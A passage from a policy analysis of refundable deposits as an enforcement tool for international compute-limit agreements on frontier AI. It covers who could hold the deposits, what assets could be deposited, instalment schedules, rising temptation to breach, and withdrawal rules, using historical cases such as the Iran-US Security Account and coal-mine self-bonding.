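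Another option is to penalize parties that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members put tariffs on goods from countries outside it, and *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a simplified version in an experiment. In theory, the threat of tariffs can sometimes persuade every country to join, so that members never have to impose them, but in other cases only some countries join. A compute club could restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips as well as to its markets, which would slow their AI development and give them a reason to join. The chip restrictions would work only against outsiders that could not make the chips or buy them elsewhere.

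## Who holds the deposit and what it consists of

The calculations so far assume a perfect holder, one that always keeps the deposit after a finding of breach and always returns it otherwise. Salizzoni and colleagues assume the same of the intermediary in their model, which they say has to observe how the players behave and whether they have paid, keep the money, apply the refund rule announced before play began, and stay solvent. The model's intermediary is always solvent because it never owes a player more than that player paid in. A real bank lends out its customers' money and can fail, so the parties would want a custodian that keeps the deposits separate from its own assets. In a compute agreement, the adjudicator would do most of the observing and the holder would act on its findings.

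In this model, everyone has to trust the intermediary instead of the players. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme moves the commitment problem without removing it. Moving it can still help, because A gains 4 by breaking its word, while a holder with no AI program of its own lacks that incentive. But if A is found in breach, it would be willing to spend almost the whole value of the deposit to get it back, so a larger deposit also puts more pressure on the holder.

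A holder can fail by returning a deposit it should keep or by keeping one it should return. In the one-year agreement, with a detection probability of 0.5, a false-alarm probability of 0.1 and a refund after a year, the workable deposits ran from 11.1 to 31.6. If the holder gives in after one finding in five and returns the money, the smallest deposit that deters A rises to 13.9. The largest worth paying rises to 34.9, because the holder also forgives some false findings. If the holder never gives in but a government or court permanently blocks one refund in ten, the smallest deposit is 12.3 and the largest is only 22.1.

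Some deposit still works if the holder lets off up to about 78 percent of the parties found in breach, but no deposit works once the chance of a blocked refund exceeds about 26 percent. On these numbers, the parties should worry more about getting their money back than about a lenient holder.

### The Security Account of Iran and the United States

Hostile states have used a neutral holder before. The United States froze Iran's assets after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in 1979. The two countries settled the crisis through Algeria in January 1981 and created a tribunal in The Hague to decide financial claims by each country's citizens and companies against the other's government, along with certain disputes between the governments. Iran got much of its money back, and the United States lifted the court orders that American claimants had obtained against Iranian property.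 In exchange, the claimants got a Security Account, a fund of Iranian money to pay the tribunal's awards against Iran.

The parties divided the holder's work. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), a Dutch bank kept the money, the Algerian central bank acted as escrow agent, and the tribunal's president would certify when Iran had paid every award. Any remaining money would then go back to Iran. The parties to the banking agreement waived their immunity in disputes about it, but anyone suing the Dutch bank had to do so in Amsterdam. Neither bank had to accept a tribunal ruling that damaged its rights under the agreement.

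In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to the Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, and for many years it did. On November 5, 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $253.6 million. Iran did not make up the missing $246.4 million, and the United States brought a claim in September 1993.

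Iran argued that the account already held more than enough. Only two private claims were left, for at most $62 million before interest, and Iran pledged to add money if an award required it. It also blamed its failure to replenish the account on falling oil prices, its war with Iraq and what it called American wrongdoing. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected these arguments in December 2000. The parties had agreed on a fixed floor of $500 million, and the judges could not have determined a "sufficient" amount without first deciding all the remaining cases.

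The ruling had little force, however. The tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since 1992 but declined to order payment because it expected Iran to comply. It also refused to let the United States restore the balance by paying any future debts to Iran into the account. *Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk* (2000) agreed that stating this expectation of compliance "should be sufficient".

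Iran still paid nothing, and the United States went back to the tribunal. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) came almost twelve years after the shortfall. In it, the judges conceded that their expectation had been wrong and "requested" Iran to comply, which is how the tribunal normally words an order. They noted that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They also refused a US request to suspend Iran's own claims until it paid, because their job was to decide those claims.

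The money Iran had already handed over served its purpose. Iran told the tribunal that all the awards had been paid, and by the 2003 hearing no private American claim was outstanding. The promise to add more money failed for the same reason that fines fail against states. This is encouraging for deposits, but the account paid creditors and was never a penalty, so it does not show that a neutral bank would keep a powerful state's money after finding that state in breach.

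The account also shows how refunds can be delayed. Even after the private claims were paid, an American counterclaim in another case could keep the account open, because it might still have led to an award against Iran. In 2000, one judge complained that this counterclaim had been dormant for 19 years. A compute agreement should therefore set a date on which the holder must return a deposit unless the adjudicator has found a breach, so that a rival can't delay the refund by keeping a case open indefinitely.

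### Who could hold a compute deposit

State immunity affects every choice of holder. As a rule, a country's courts cannot seize another state's public property, and central bank money has especially strong protection. This helps the depositor because it makes it hard for unrelated creditors to take the deposit. But if the holder is itself a state or an international organization, its own immunity may stop a party from suing it for a refund. Governments can also change the rules, as the US Congress did in 2012 when it passed a law letting victims of terrorism collect about $1.75 billion in bonds belonging to Iran's central bank. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016.

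An **international bank** would have the skills and probably the legal protection to hold the deposit. The obvious candidate is the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which is owned by central banks, including those of the United States and China. Swiss courts once refused to let Argentina's creditors seize the reserves Argentina kept there. The bank's members are more likely to cause trouble than outside creditors. In March 2022, the bank suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services. A deposit in dollars would carry another risk, because large dollar payments usually pass through American banks, so the United States could obstruct a refund to China even if the holder wanted to pay.

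A **neutral state** has courts and police, and a reputation to protect, but it also has trade and security interests that a large party can threaten. It also may not stay neutral. Switzerland, for example, adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022.

A country that places a deposit abroad could lose access to it over a separate dispute, as Russia did with its foreign reserves. Russia had placed the money abroad for ordinary financial reasons, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of it. Most of that is in the European Union, mainly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Western governments later said that the money would stay frozen until Russia ended the war and compensated Ukraine.

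China could reasonably expect the same to happen to a compute deposit in Europe during a war over Taiwan, even if it had kept to the limit. If China put the chance of a block above 26 percent, it would refuse any deposit large enough to deter it in the one-year example. The holder's government could promise to exempt the deposits from sanctions, but it might break that promise during a war.

If a **court or tribunal** held the money, it would not have to rely on a separate bank to carry out its ruling. But a party can sometimes prevent a tribunal from ruling. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The refund rule therefore has to specify what happens to the deposit if there is no ruling. An automatic refund would give a violator a reason to block the tribunal. If the tribunal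 kept the money instead, a compliant party could lose its deposit because a rival had blocked the ruling.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives an example of the harsher default. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. This made the punishment hard to block and easy to trigger on weak evidence. An automatic refund seems better for a compute deposit, given how much blocked refunds discourage parties from joining. However, the judges would have to be in office before anyone paid in.

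**Each rival could hold the other's deposit**, which would avoid the search for a trustworthy outsider. But if the deposits are cash, they cancel out. Suppose A and B each hold 12 of the other's money. If A exceeds the limit and B keeps A's 12, A keeps B's 12 in return. A loses nothing overall, so its temptation is still 4. The exchange works only if each asset is worth far more to its owner than to the owner's rival. If A's deposit is worth 12 to A and B's is worth only 2 to A, A loses 10 overall when both are seized.

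The threat of a double seizure also gives A some protection by discouraging B from inventing a breach. A would need that protection because it could hardly sue B in B's own courts unless B had waived its immunity.

A **smart contract** is a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, that can hold digital money and release it under a fixed rule. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest it as a possible intermediary, though they leave open how well it could replace a trusted institution. Nobody can bribe the program, but it can't inspect a data center, so someone has to report whether a party kept to the limit, and a government would pressure that person instead. A programming error could also cost a party its whole deposit.

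A smart contract's rule may not be final, because the blockchain's users can agree to override it. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in a large smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and most users agreed to rewrite the ledger to undo the theft. Digital money is also risky to hold as a deposit. Tokens tied to the dollar usually depend on a company that can freeze them, and the price of independent cryptocurrencies can fall by half in a year. For a deposit of $12 billion between governments, a smart contract would probably be most useful as a public record of the rule, with the deposit itself held elsewhere in ordinary assets.

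### What the parties could deposit

A good deposit keeps its value to the party that pays it, is expensive for that party to replace, and is of little use to anyone who might want it forfeited.

| Asset | Value to the depositor | Replacing it | Use to whoever receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Steady, apart from inflation | Costs the full amount | Full value |
| Bonds of a third country | Fairly steady | Costs the full price | Full value |
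| A state's own bonds | Nothing lost until it repays them | Free if it refuses to repay | Uncertain |
| A company's shares | Rises if a breach succeeds | Expensive after a successful breach | Full value, perhaps with votes |
| AI chips | Falls quickly | Depends on supply | Adds to the recipient's compute |
| The party's own guarantee | Nothing lost until it pays | Free if it refuses to pay | Uncertain |

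Cash is the simplest choice, but a fixed sum may matter less to a party that AI has made much richer. Bonds pay interest, which reduces the cost of waiting for the refund.

Salizzoni and colleagues mention sovereign bonds as possible collateral for climate and trade agreements, but how well these work depends on who issued them. If A deposits bonds issued by B, B can make the deposit worthless by refusing to pay. If A deposits its own bonds, it has handed over only a promise, much like a pledge to pay a fine. The holder could address this by selling forfeited bonds to ordinary investors. To avoid paying, A would then have to default on investors who had nothing to do with the dispute, which would hurt its future borrowing.

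Unlike the other assets in the table, shares become more valuable after a successful breach, so the owners can deposit less at today's prices. The hypothetical $600 billion company in the earlier example would gain 20 percent, or $120 billion, in value by exceeding the limit. With a detection probability of 0.5, and leaving aside delay and false alarms, a cash deposit would have to exceed $240 billion. A deposit of shares would have to be just over a third of the company, worth about $200 billion today and $240 billion after the breach. It could include the founders' own shares, so that the people making the decision would lose their own money.

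But whoever received a third of a leading AI company could gain a great deal of influence over frontier development. The holder should probably have no votes while it keeps the shares, and no rival should be allowed to acquire them afterwards. Shares also stop working as a deterrent when the gain from a breach is very large. If a breach would double the company's value, the owners would have to deposit the whole company.

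### Promises instead of assets: American coal mines

A guarantee is attractive because it ties up no money, but American coal mining shows that it can be dangerous to accept one from the party it is supposed to restrain. A 1977 law requires a coal company to post a bond for the cost of restoring the land before it starts to mine. Most bonds are issued by an insurer or backed by collateral, but a state could let a financially healthy company "self-bond", meaning the company simply promised to pay.

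Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. In May 2015, Wyoming ruled that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and had to replace $411 million of its self-bonds with more secure guarantees. Alpha filed for bankruptcy that August without having done so.

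Wyoming settled for a priority claim on $61 million of Alpha's assets. It later accepted a similar claim on $75 million from Arch, which had self-bonds of about $486 million there. Each claim covered roughly 15 percent of what the company had promised. The state could have tried to close the mines, but that would have destroyed jobs and cut off the income that was supposed to pay for the clean-up.

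Wyoming was fortunate that the companies or their successors replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees as the companies came out of bankruptcy. The state was not left with the whole cleanup bill, but for a time it had very little security for the mines.

The promises lost their value in the same downturn that made the state need them. An AI developer's guarantee would have a similar weakness, since a company that was falling behind might be both tempted to break the limit and unable to pay if it did. A state's guarantee would have a different weakness, because the state would usually have the money but no bankruptcy court could make it pay even 15 percent.

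### Escrow for American commitments about AI

Patell and Guest have published the closest thing to a deposit proposal for states developing frontier AI, though it concerns a broader promise than a compute limit. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI that would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States would promise not to use its AI to threaten other countries' existence, and Patell and Guest ask how it could make that promise credible.

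Many of the usual signals fail here. An aggressive government would willingly accept a sunk cost to avoid an attack while it waited for its advantage. Damage to its reputation might not deter it from breaking a promise to an adversary, because American voters might not punish the breach and a dominant state would need other countries' goodwill less. In an escrow, the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise, so the penalty would not depend on how anyone reacted. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising signals, but they see three difficulties.

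One question is when to return the assets. If the United States gets them back on a fixed date, or when AI reaches some level of capability, it can wait for the refund and then attack. One solution is to use an asset that can stay in escrow forever while its owner keeps using it. Patell and Guest suggest computing power. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the refund could come well after the United States reaches the specified level of capability, which would give its rivals time to negotiate a new international order or catch up.

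Chips held abroad would suit a compute limit in some ways, because the host could meter their power use and a compliant party could keep using them. In the one-year example, a cash deposit of 11.1 costs a compliant party 2.1, about half of which comes from waiting to get the deposit back. If the deposit were instead chips that A could use all year, the cost would fall to about 1.0, from the risk of a false alarm, plus any extra cost of running the chips abroad.

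Chips lose value. If they lost 30 percent a year, A would have to deposit about $15.9 billion worth to still have $11.1 billion at stake at the end of the year. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is around 530,000 chips like the H100, which would draw about 530 megawatts. Few small neutral countries have that much electricity to spare. A host that seized the chips could also exceed even the loosest proposed training ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about 55 days. The agreement would be safer if it required the host to disable forfeited chips.

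The second difficulty is how much to place in escrow. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive government would be very hard to get through Congress, and a smaller one might look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made immensely rich. Patell and Guest suggest raising the amount as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts. An artifact would make a good hostage in some ways, because it is irreplaceable and gives a foreign holder no military advantage. But a president who expected to dominate the world might give up a founding document as readily as John Marshal risked the son he had handed over as a hostage.

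The third difficulty is that the United States might use its powerful AI to take the assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so the United States would have to attack both at once. This is harder than attacking the other country alone, though perhaps not much harder for a state with such an advantage. The holder must also be able to destroy the assets quickly, which favors chips over shares or land.

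Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to any of this today, and they are not sure that it should. They add that the escrow might not need to reassure rivals completely. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only a little more confidence to refrain from attacking. That argument is weaker for a compute deposit, which has to outweigh a party's own temptation to break the limit as well as reassure its rivals.

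The threat of force, on the other hand, should be smaller under a compute limit. The American promise would be tested only once the United States had powerful AI, whereas a party can breach a compute limit long before its new model is finished. If inspectors find the breach before then, the holder faces a state with roughly the power it had when it paid in, but if they find it after the training run has succeeded, the holder may have to defend the deposit against a state using the system that the limit was meant to prevent.

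## Deposits over time: instalments, the end date and rising stakes

A compute agreement may well have an end date, because a government that refuses to give up frontier AI forever might still accept a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the example of Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

As the three-year example in the first section showed, retaliation alone can't protect an agreement with a known end date. Cheating in the last year can't be punished later, and once the parties expect cheating in that year, the threat of retaliation fails in the earlier years too. A refund due at the end of the last year prevents this by giving each party something to lose if it cheats that year.

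Suppose the agreement between A and B lasts five years, detection is certain and the discount factor is 0.9. The refund arrives at the end of the fifth year along with that year's other payoffs, so A doesn't discount it separately. As in the one-year agreement, a stake of 4 is just enough to deter A in the last year.

In the fourth year, A would lose 5.4 from retaliation, which is more than its temptation of 4. In the third year, it would lose 5.4 + 4.86 = 10.26, and in earlier years still more. Retaliation is therefore enough to deter A in every year but the last, as long as both parties expect the deposits to sustain the agreement in the fifth.

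### Paying the stake in instalments

A needs to have 4 at stake by the start of the fifth year, and it doesn't have to pay the money at the beginning. Salizzoni and colleagues study deposits that players build up as they go. Each round of their game runs as follows:

1. All players choose their actions at the same time.
2. Everyone sees what the others did and receives the round's payoff.
3. Each player decides whether to pay the instalment prescribed for that round, and everyone sees who paid.

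The intermediary pays refunds after the last round. If everyone has followed the plan, everyone gets a refund. A player departs from the plan by missing an instalment or taking the wrong action. The first player to depart loses everything it has paid in, while the others get their own deposits back. After a departure, nobody pays further instalments, and for the remaining rounds the players switch to whichever equilibrium of the one-round game is worst for the player that departed. For A and B, that equilibrium is the open race.

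Paying is voluntary, so each instalment has to be worth paying. Suppose A must pay the whole 4 at the end of the fourth year. If it refuses, it keeps the 4 and gets 0 in the race that follows. If it pays, it gets 6 plus its refund of 4 a year later, which together are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of payment. Paying therefore leaves it 9 − 4 = 5 better off than refusing.

The main theorem says when this can be done in general. Let cₜ be what a player gets in round t by following the plan, bₜ the most it could get in that round by departing from the plan alone, and n its payoff in each round of the punishment. Salizzoni and colleagues start from plans that would work in a game without an end, with a little to spare. For every player and every round,

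cₜ + δcₜ₊₁ + δ²cₜ₊₂ + … ≥ bₜ + δn + δ²n + … + ε,

where δ is the discount factor and ε is a fixed amount above zero. (If bₜ is smaller than cₜ, then cₜ takes its place.) For A, the left side is 60 and the best departure is worth 10, so ε can be as large as 50.

By the theorem, for any such plan there is a finite number of rounds, T*, that is long enough for deposits to enforce it. In every game of at least T* rounds, some schedule of instalments and refunds makes the plan a subgame perfect equilibrium from the first round to the last. Together with older results on repeated games, this means that patient enough players can get as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it gets in its worst one-round equilibrium.

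The proof uses a constant instalment of ½(1 − δ)ε per round, which is 2.5 a year for A. Even if A paid this forever and never got it back, the present value of its payments would be at most 25, half of ε. The holder's total grows by 2.5 a year, so in a long enough game it becomes large enough to deter a breach near the end.

This scheme is only a device for the proof. With A's and B's payoffs, the formula guarantees success only for agreements lasting at least 438 years. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is far from tight and give a better way to design the instalments.

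### The cheapest schedule

If a player follows the plan, its only cost is going without its money until the refund. An instalment dₜ paid in round t of a T-round game costs (δᵗ⁻¹ − δᵀ⁻¹)dₜ in present value, so later instalments are cheaper. The best schedule minimises the sum of these costs subject to three constraints:

- in every round, following the plan is worth at least as much as the best departure, counting the instalments still to pay and the refund;
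- the refund is no larger than the total the player has paid in;
- no instalment is larger than what the player gets from cooperating in that round.

These conditions are linear in the instalments and the refund, so finding the cheapest solution is a linear program, which a computer can solve almost instantly. Each player has its own program because no money moves between players. In the cheapest solution, the refund always equals the total the player paid in.

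In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest stake that works is the payoff from defecting alone minus the payoff from cooperating. For A that is 10 − 6 = 4. This minimum doesn't depend on the discount factor or the length of the game, because cooperation is always hardest to sustain in the last round.

Salizzoni and colleagues also calculate the shortest game in which the scheme works. They plot several prisoner's dilemmas from earlier research, and for most of them two or three rounds are enough. A and B need two years. Each complies in the first year because of the threat of retaliation, pays 4 at the end of that year, and complies in the second to get the 4 back. In this model the players pay only after they have acted, so a one-year agreement would need a deposit before the year began, as in the earlier sections.

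A larger temptation requires a longer agreement. If A could get 16 by exceeding the limit, its temptation would be 10. Since it can't pay more than 6 in any year, it would need at least two instalments, and therefore at least three years. Three years are still too few, because keeping the limit for that long is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26, only 0.26 more than an immediate breach, and A would lose more than that by waiting for its refund. A four-year agreement works, for example with instalments of 1.2, 4.4 and 4.4.

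### The price of a milder punishment

In these schemes, everyone retaliates by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts the innocent players as well as the defector. In a compute agreement, it would also restart the race. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore consider a gentler response. In their game, each player can contribute one unit to a common pot, which is multiplied by λ and split equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. After one player defects, k of the others keep contributing and the rest stop.

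With eight players and λ = 4, for example, each player gets 3 a round if everyone contributes, and a player that withholds its unit gains an extra 0.5 in that round. If nobody contributes afterwards, everyone gets 0. If four players keep contributing, the group still gains 12 a round, half of what it would gain under full cooperation. But the defector shares in what they produce and gets 2 a round, only 1 less than under full cooperation. If six keep contributing, the defector gets 3, the same as under full cooperation, so retaliation no longer deters it.

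Leniency therefore requires larger deposits. In a ten-round version with eight players, the refund needed to keep everyone contributing rises as more players carry on after a defection, and falls as λ rises. The deposits also have to deter the k remaining contributors from stopping, since each would otherwise gain by doing so.

This could matter for a compute agreement with several members. If one slightly exceeded its limit, the others might prefer to take its deposit and keep to their own limits, and a larger deposit would let them do so without encouraging more breaches. With only two parties there is less room for leniency, because B gets −3 if it alone keeps to the limit.

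### What the theorem assumes

The model assumes that everyone sees every action. If violations had a 50% chance of being detected and there were no false alarms, retaliation would no longer be enough in either of the last two years of the agreement between A and B. The final stake would have to be 8 instead of 4, and A would have to pay part of it by the end of the third year. Salizzoni and colleagues name imperfect monitoring as the most immediate extension of their work, and it is probably the most important one for compute.

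The players also know one another's payoffs, and the intermediary always follows the refund rule. Real holders may not follow it, for the reasons given in the previous section. Uncertainty about payoffs is easier to handle, because the designers can require compliance to be worth more than a breach by a fixed margin every year. With a margin of 3, A's final stake rises from 4 to 7. A can no longer pay all 7 at the end of the fourth year, because so large a payment would make a breach in that year too attractive. It has to pay at least 2.3 a year earlier.

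The payoffs don't have to stay the same, however. Salizzoni and colleagues apply the idea to a shared natural resource, where the gain from taking too much depends on how much is left. They find that the argument still works if a player's gain from departing from the plan has a fixed ceiling. It is far from clear that the gain from exceeding a compute limit has one.

### Paying early or late

Paying late is cheaper, but it leaves A with little to lose in the early years. The table compares four ways of building a stake of 4 for the five-year agreement, assuming the holder pays no interest. Costs are given as of the end of the first year.

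| When A pays | Cost of waiting | At stake in year one | At stake in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at the end of year four | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at the end of each of the first four years | 0.81 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 at the end of year one | 1.38 | 0 | 4 |
| Three equal payments: two years before the limit starts, one year before, and at the start | 2.33 | 4 | 4 |

With the original payoffs, all four schedules deter a breach, and the latest payment is best because it costs least. The early schedules protect against a change in those payoffs. Suppose a new government takes office in A at the start of the third year and concludes that breaking the limit would give it a lasting lead, worth 5 a year in the race that follows. A breach is then worth 10 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 18.55. If A has already paid its 4, keeping the limit is worth 19.5, including the refund, so A keeps it. If A has paid nothing and owes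 the whole 4 next year, keeping the limit is worth only 15.9. If it has paid two of the four yearly instalments, keeping the limit is worth 17.6. In both of these cases, A does better by breaching.

Salizzoni and colleagues make the same point about international agreements. They see early departure as the main hazard, so they recommend paying more of the stake early, although this costs more.

The climate proposal by Hovi and colleagues goes further. Each country would deposit a significant amount when it ratified the treaty, and more every year until the commitment period began. It would receive its refund at the end of that period. They illustrate the system with an agreement between the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe.

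The fourth row of the table follows this pattern. It is the most expensive option, but the only one that puts money at stake in the first year, and it also covers the years before the limit applies. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, five years before the first period began. Under this system, it would have paid in throughout the years its emissions were rising, and each payment would have given the other countries a chance to see whether it still meant to comply. Interest on the deposits would remove most of the extra cost.

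A compute agreement would probably need a preparation stage too, while inspectors counted chips and installed their instruments. The parties could pay into their deposits during that stage. If one of them stopped paying, the others would know before they had limited their own compute at all.

Gersbach (2021) describes a different pattern for climate treaties, a "refunding club" whose fund pays out part of its money each year in proportion to each country's emissions cuts. Yearly payouts reward effort promptly, but for a fixed-term compute limit they would have to leave enough in the fund for the last year, when the parties have nothing else to lose.

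### A temptation that grows

So far A's temptation has been 4 every year, but it could easily rise. A party that stays within its limit can still buy chips and improve its algorithms, so each year a breach might produce a more powerful model in less time. Suppose the temptation is 4 when the agreement starts and doubles every year, to 8 in year one, 16 in year two and 32 in year three. A stake of 20 is enough through year two but not in year three.

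Paying in more at the start helps little, because each doubling of the stake delays failure by only one year. A stake of 200 would fail in year six and a stake of 2,000 in year nine.

An expected collapse can also weaken the limit in earlier years. If both parties expect the limit to collapse in year three and the holder to keep both deposits, the threat of losing the deposit doesn't deter them in year two. By keeping the limit in year two, A would get 6 and then lose 20 a year later, for a total of −12. By exceeding it, A would get 22 and lose its 20 at once, for a total of 2. A stake of 20 therefore protects the first years only if the holder refunds it, or the parties increase it, before the temptation to exceed the limit outgrows it.

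Patell and Guest discuss a more extreme version, which they call the power-shift problem. To reassure rivals today, a signal must also reassure them about a future in which AI has made the sender far more powerful. They therefore doubt that an affordable sum in escrow, or concern for reputation, would restrain a dominant state.

They distinguish this from the "type shift" problem, in which a country's intentions change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Deposits deal with this better than most signals do, because a new government inherits the old one's stake. But the parties would have to make the deposit large enough to deter the most aggressive government they thought likely, which might be very different from the one that signed.

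If a compute limit stops every party from becoming that powerful, the shift in power is smaller. A breach still becomes more valuable over time, and how much more depends on how far chips and algorithms improve while the limit is in force.

### Less time to respond

An agreement can also weaken even if the gain from breaking it does not grow. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower both pause their research on AI capabilities, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, their research capacity doubles only once a year. The gap between them stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

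That period is the leader's response window. If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program and the two countries race; otherwise, the follower wins the prize. In Gan's units, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if they race, and a country whose breakout succeeds gets 3.2.

Suppose monitoring produces an average of m findings a month once a breakout has begun. The chance that it succeeds within a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country does better by keeping to the pause if

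m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383.

As the window shrinks, the countries need more frequent findings and therefore more expensive monitoring. Each will pay at most the 1.5 it gains over a race, and monitoring costs 27 per unit of m, so m cannot exceed 0.056. Together these conditions require a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

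| Change to the model | Shortest workable window | Pause holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's safety research, and each can verify this | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheaper monitoring lets the countries do more of it. The figure of 31.8 months is the limit of what the model can describe, because after that point the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much as in the first row, the pause would never start.

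These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. If compute doubled every three months, the first figure would fall from 18.9 to 10.9 months. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and no pause between them would hold at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The model counts overtaking the paused leader as a victory, but in its simulation of a breakout at the start of the pause, the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, restarts, and still reaches the final capability level first.

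Deterrence is also weaker here than it sounds, because a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time with just enough monitoring to deter it. A country complies because breaking out is no better on average than cooperating, which may not reassure a rival that fears losing control of its own future.

The model has no deposits, but adding one is simple. Suppose each country has deposited 1 in Gan's units, two thirds of what it gains from the pause, and forfeits it if the other discovers a breakout in time. A country that is caught then ends up with 0 instead of 1. ξ falls to ln(3.2 / 2.5), about 0.247, and the shortest workable window falls to 4.4 months. The pause then holds until about month 30.6, nearly as long as when monitoring costs half as much. This calculation leaves out false alarms and the cost of waiting for the refund, both of which would shorten the pause.

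In a much longer pause, the response window would eventually halve about once a year, and the deposit would have to roughly double each year to compensate. This is the same problem of exponential growth as in the example of A and B, except that here the prize stays the same and the chance of catching a breakout in time falls.

A deposit could also deter a breakout when the threat of retaliation is not credible. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, so until then no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Keeping a forfeited deposit does not add to the danger, so the threat of forfeiture could deter the follower during those months.

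### Top-ups and indexing

The parties could try to keep the stake larger than the temptation by adding to it over time. In the doubling example, they would raise it from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and then 64. This is much cheaper than depositing 64 at the start, because most of the money goes in late. But if the deposit earns no interest, holding it for a year costs A a tenth of its value. That is 3.2 for a stake of 32 and 6.4 for a stake of 64, which is more than the 6 that A gets from the agreement.

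A may therefore refuse the last top-up. Suppose the agreement ends after year four, and A has to raise its stake from 32 to 64 before that year begins. If A pays the additional 32, it can expect a gain of 6 and a refund of 64, together worth 63 today, or 31 after subtracting the payment. It would do slightly better by refusing if it could then take back the 32 it had already deposited. The previous top-up, from 16 to 32, would still have been worth paying.

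A's decision depends on the rule for refusals. In Salizzoni and colleagues' scheme, a missed payment forfeits everything, so A would pay, because it gets 31 by paying and 0 by refusing. A much lighter penalty would be enough in this example, since even a forfeit of 2 would leave A with only 30 if it refused.

The lighter penalty is preferable for a good reason. A parliament might reject a top-up because of a budget crisis, and governments could be afraid to join if that meant losing their whole deposit. They would be more afraid if they didn't know how large the top-ups might become. The agreement could cap top-ups in advance and give a party a few months to find the money, with its existing deposit still at risk during that time.

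The penalty for refusing a top-up can be light partly because everyone sees the refusal. A gains a lot from a secret breach because B keeps to the limit while A exceeds it. If A refuses a top-up first, B can resume its own program immediately, and A gets 0, the payoff from an open race. A party that meant to cheat would do better to pay the top-up and hope to escape detection, so the new stake has to be large enough to deter secret breaches too.

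A promised top-up shouldn't count as part of the stake until the party has paid it. Iran's failure to refill its Security Account after 1992 shows how long a state can resist paying even when a tribunal has ruled against it. The holder of a compute deposit would be in a stronger position, because it could deduct the penalty for not paying from the money it already held.

The parties also have to decide how large each top-up should be. If they negotiated this every year, any of them could block an increase, and A would have most reason to do so when its temptation was rising fastest. A formula agreed in advance avoids this, but the size of the stake then depends heavily on the index. If a stake of 20 rose with an economy growing at 3 percent a year, it would reach about 22 in year three, far below the temptation of 32. If it rose in proportion to compute, and compute doubled every six months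 as in Gan's model, it would reach 1,280. If it rose with the square root of compute, it would double each year, keeping pace with the temptation in the example, and reach 160.

Nobody knows which index would track the temptation to break the limits. For companies, the market value of leading developers might work, since it reflects what investors think a better model is worth. But a single discovery could raise the temptation between two payments, so the parties would need some margin even with a good index. They could also plan to end the agreement early, or tighten inspection, if the required deposit passed an agreed maximum.

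Any penalty for refusing a top-up also has to take account of the rules for leaving the agreement. If A can withdraw at short notice and get its deposit back, it will do that instead of refusing, and avoid the penalty.

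## Withdrawal from the agreement

A party that can leave and take its deposit can escape every penalty described so far. But a party may have good reasons to leave, so the agreement has to distinguish leaving from cheating and specify what the holder must do in each case.

| Event | What happens | What the holder does with A's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A exceeds the limit while still a party | Keeps all or part of it |
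| Withdrawal | A gives notice and keeps the limit until the notice runs out | Holds it until a final inspection, then refunds it, perhaps minus an exit charge |
| Expiry | The agreed term ends | Refunds it after a final inspection |
| Termination by consent | All the parties agree to stop | Refunds it, unless an investigation of A is still open |

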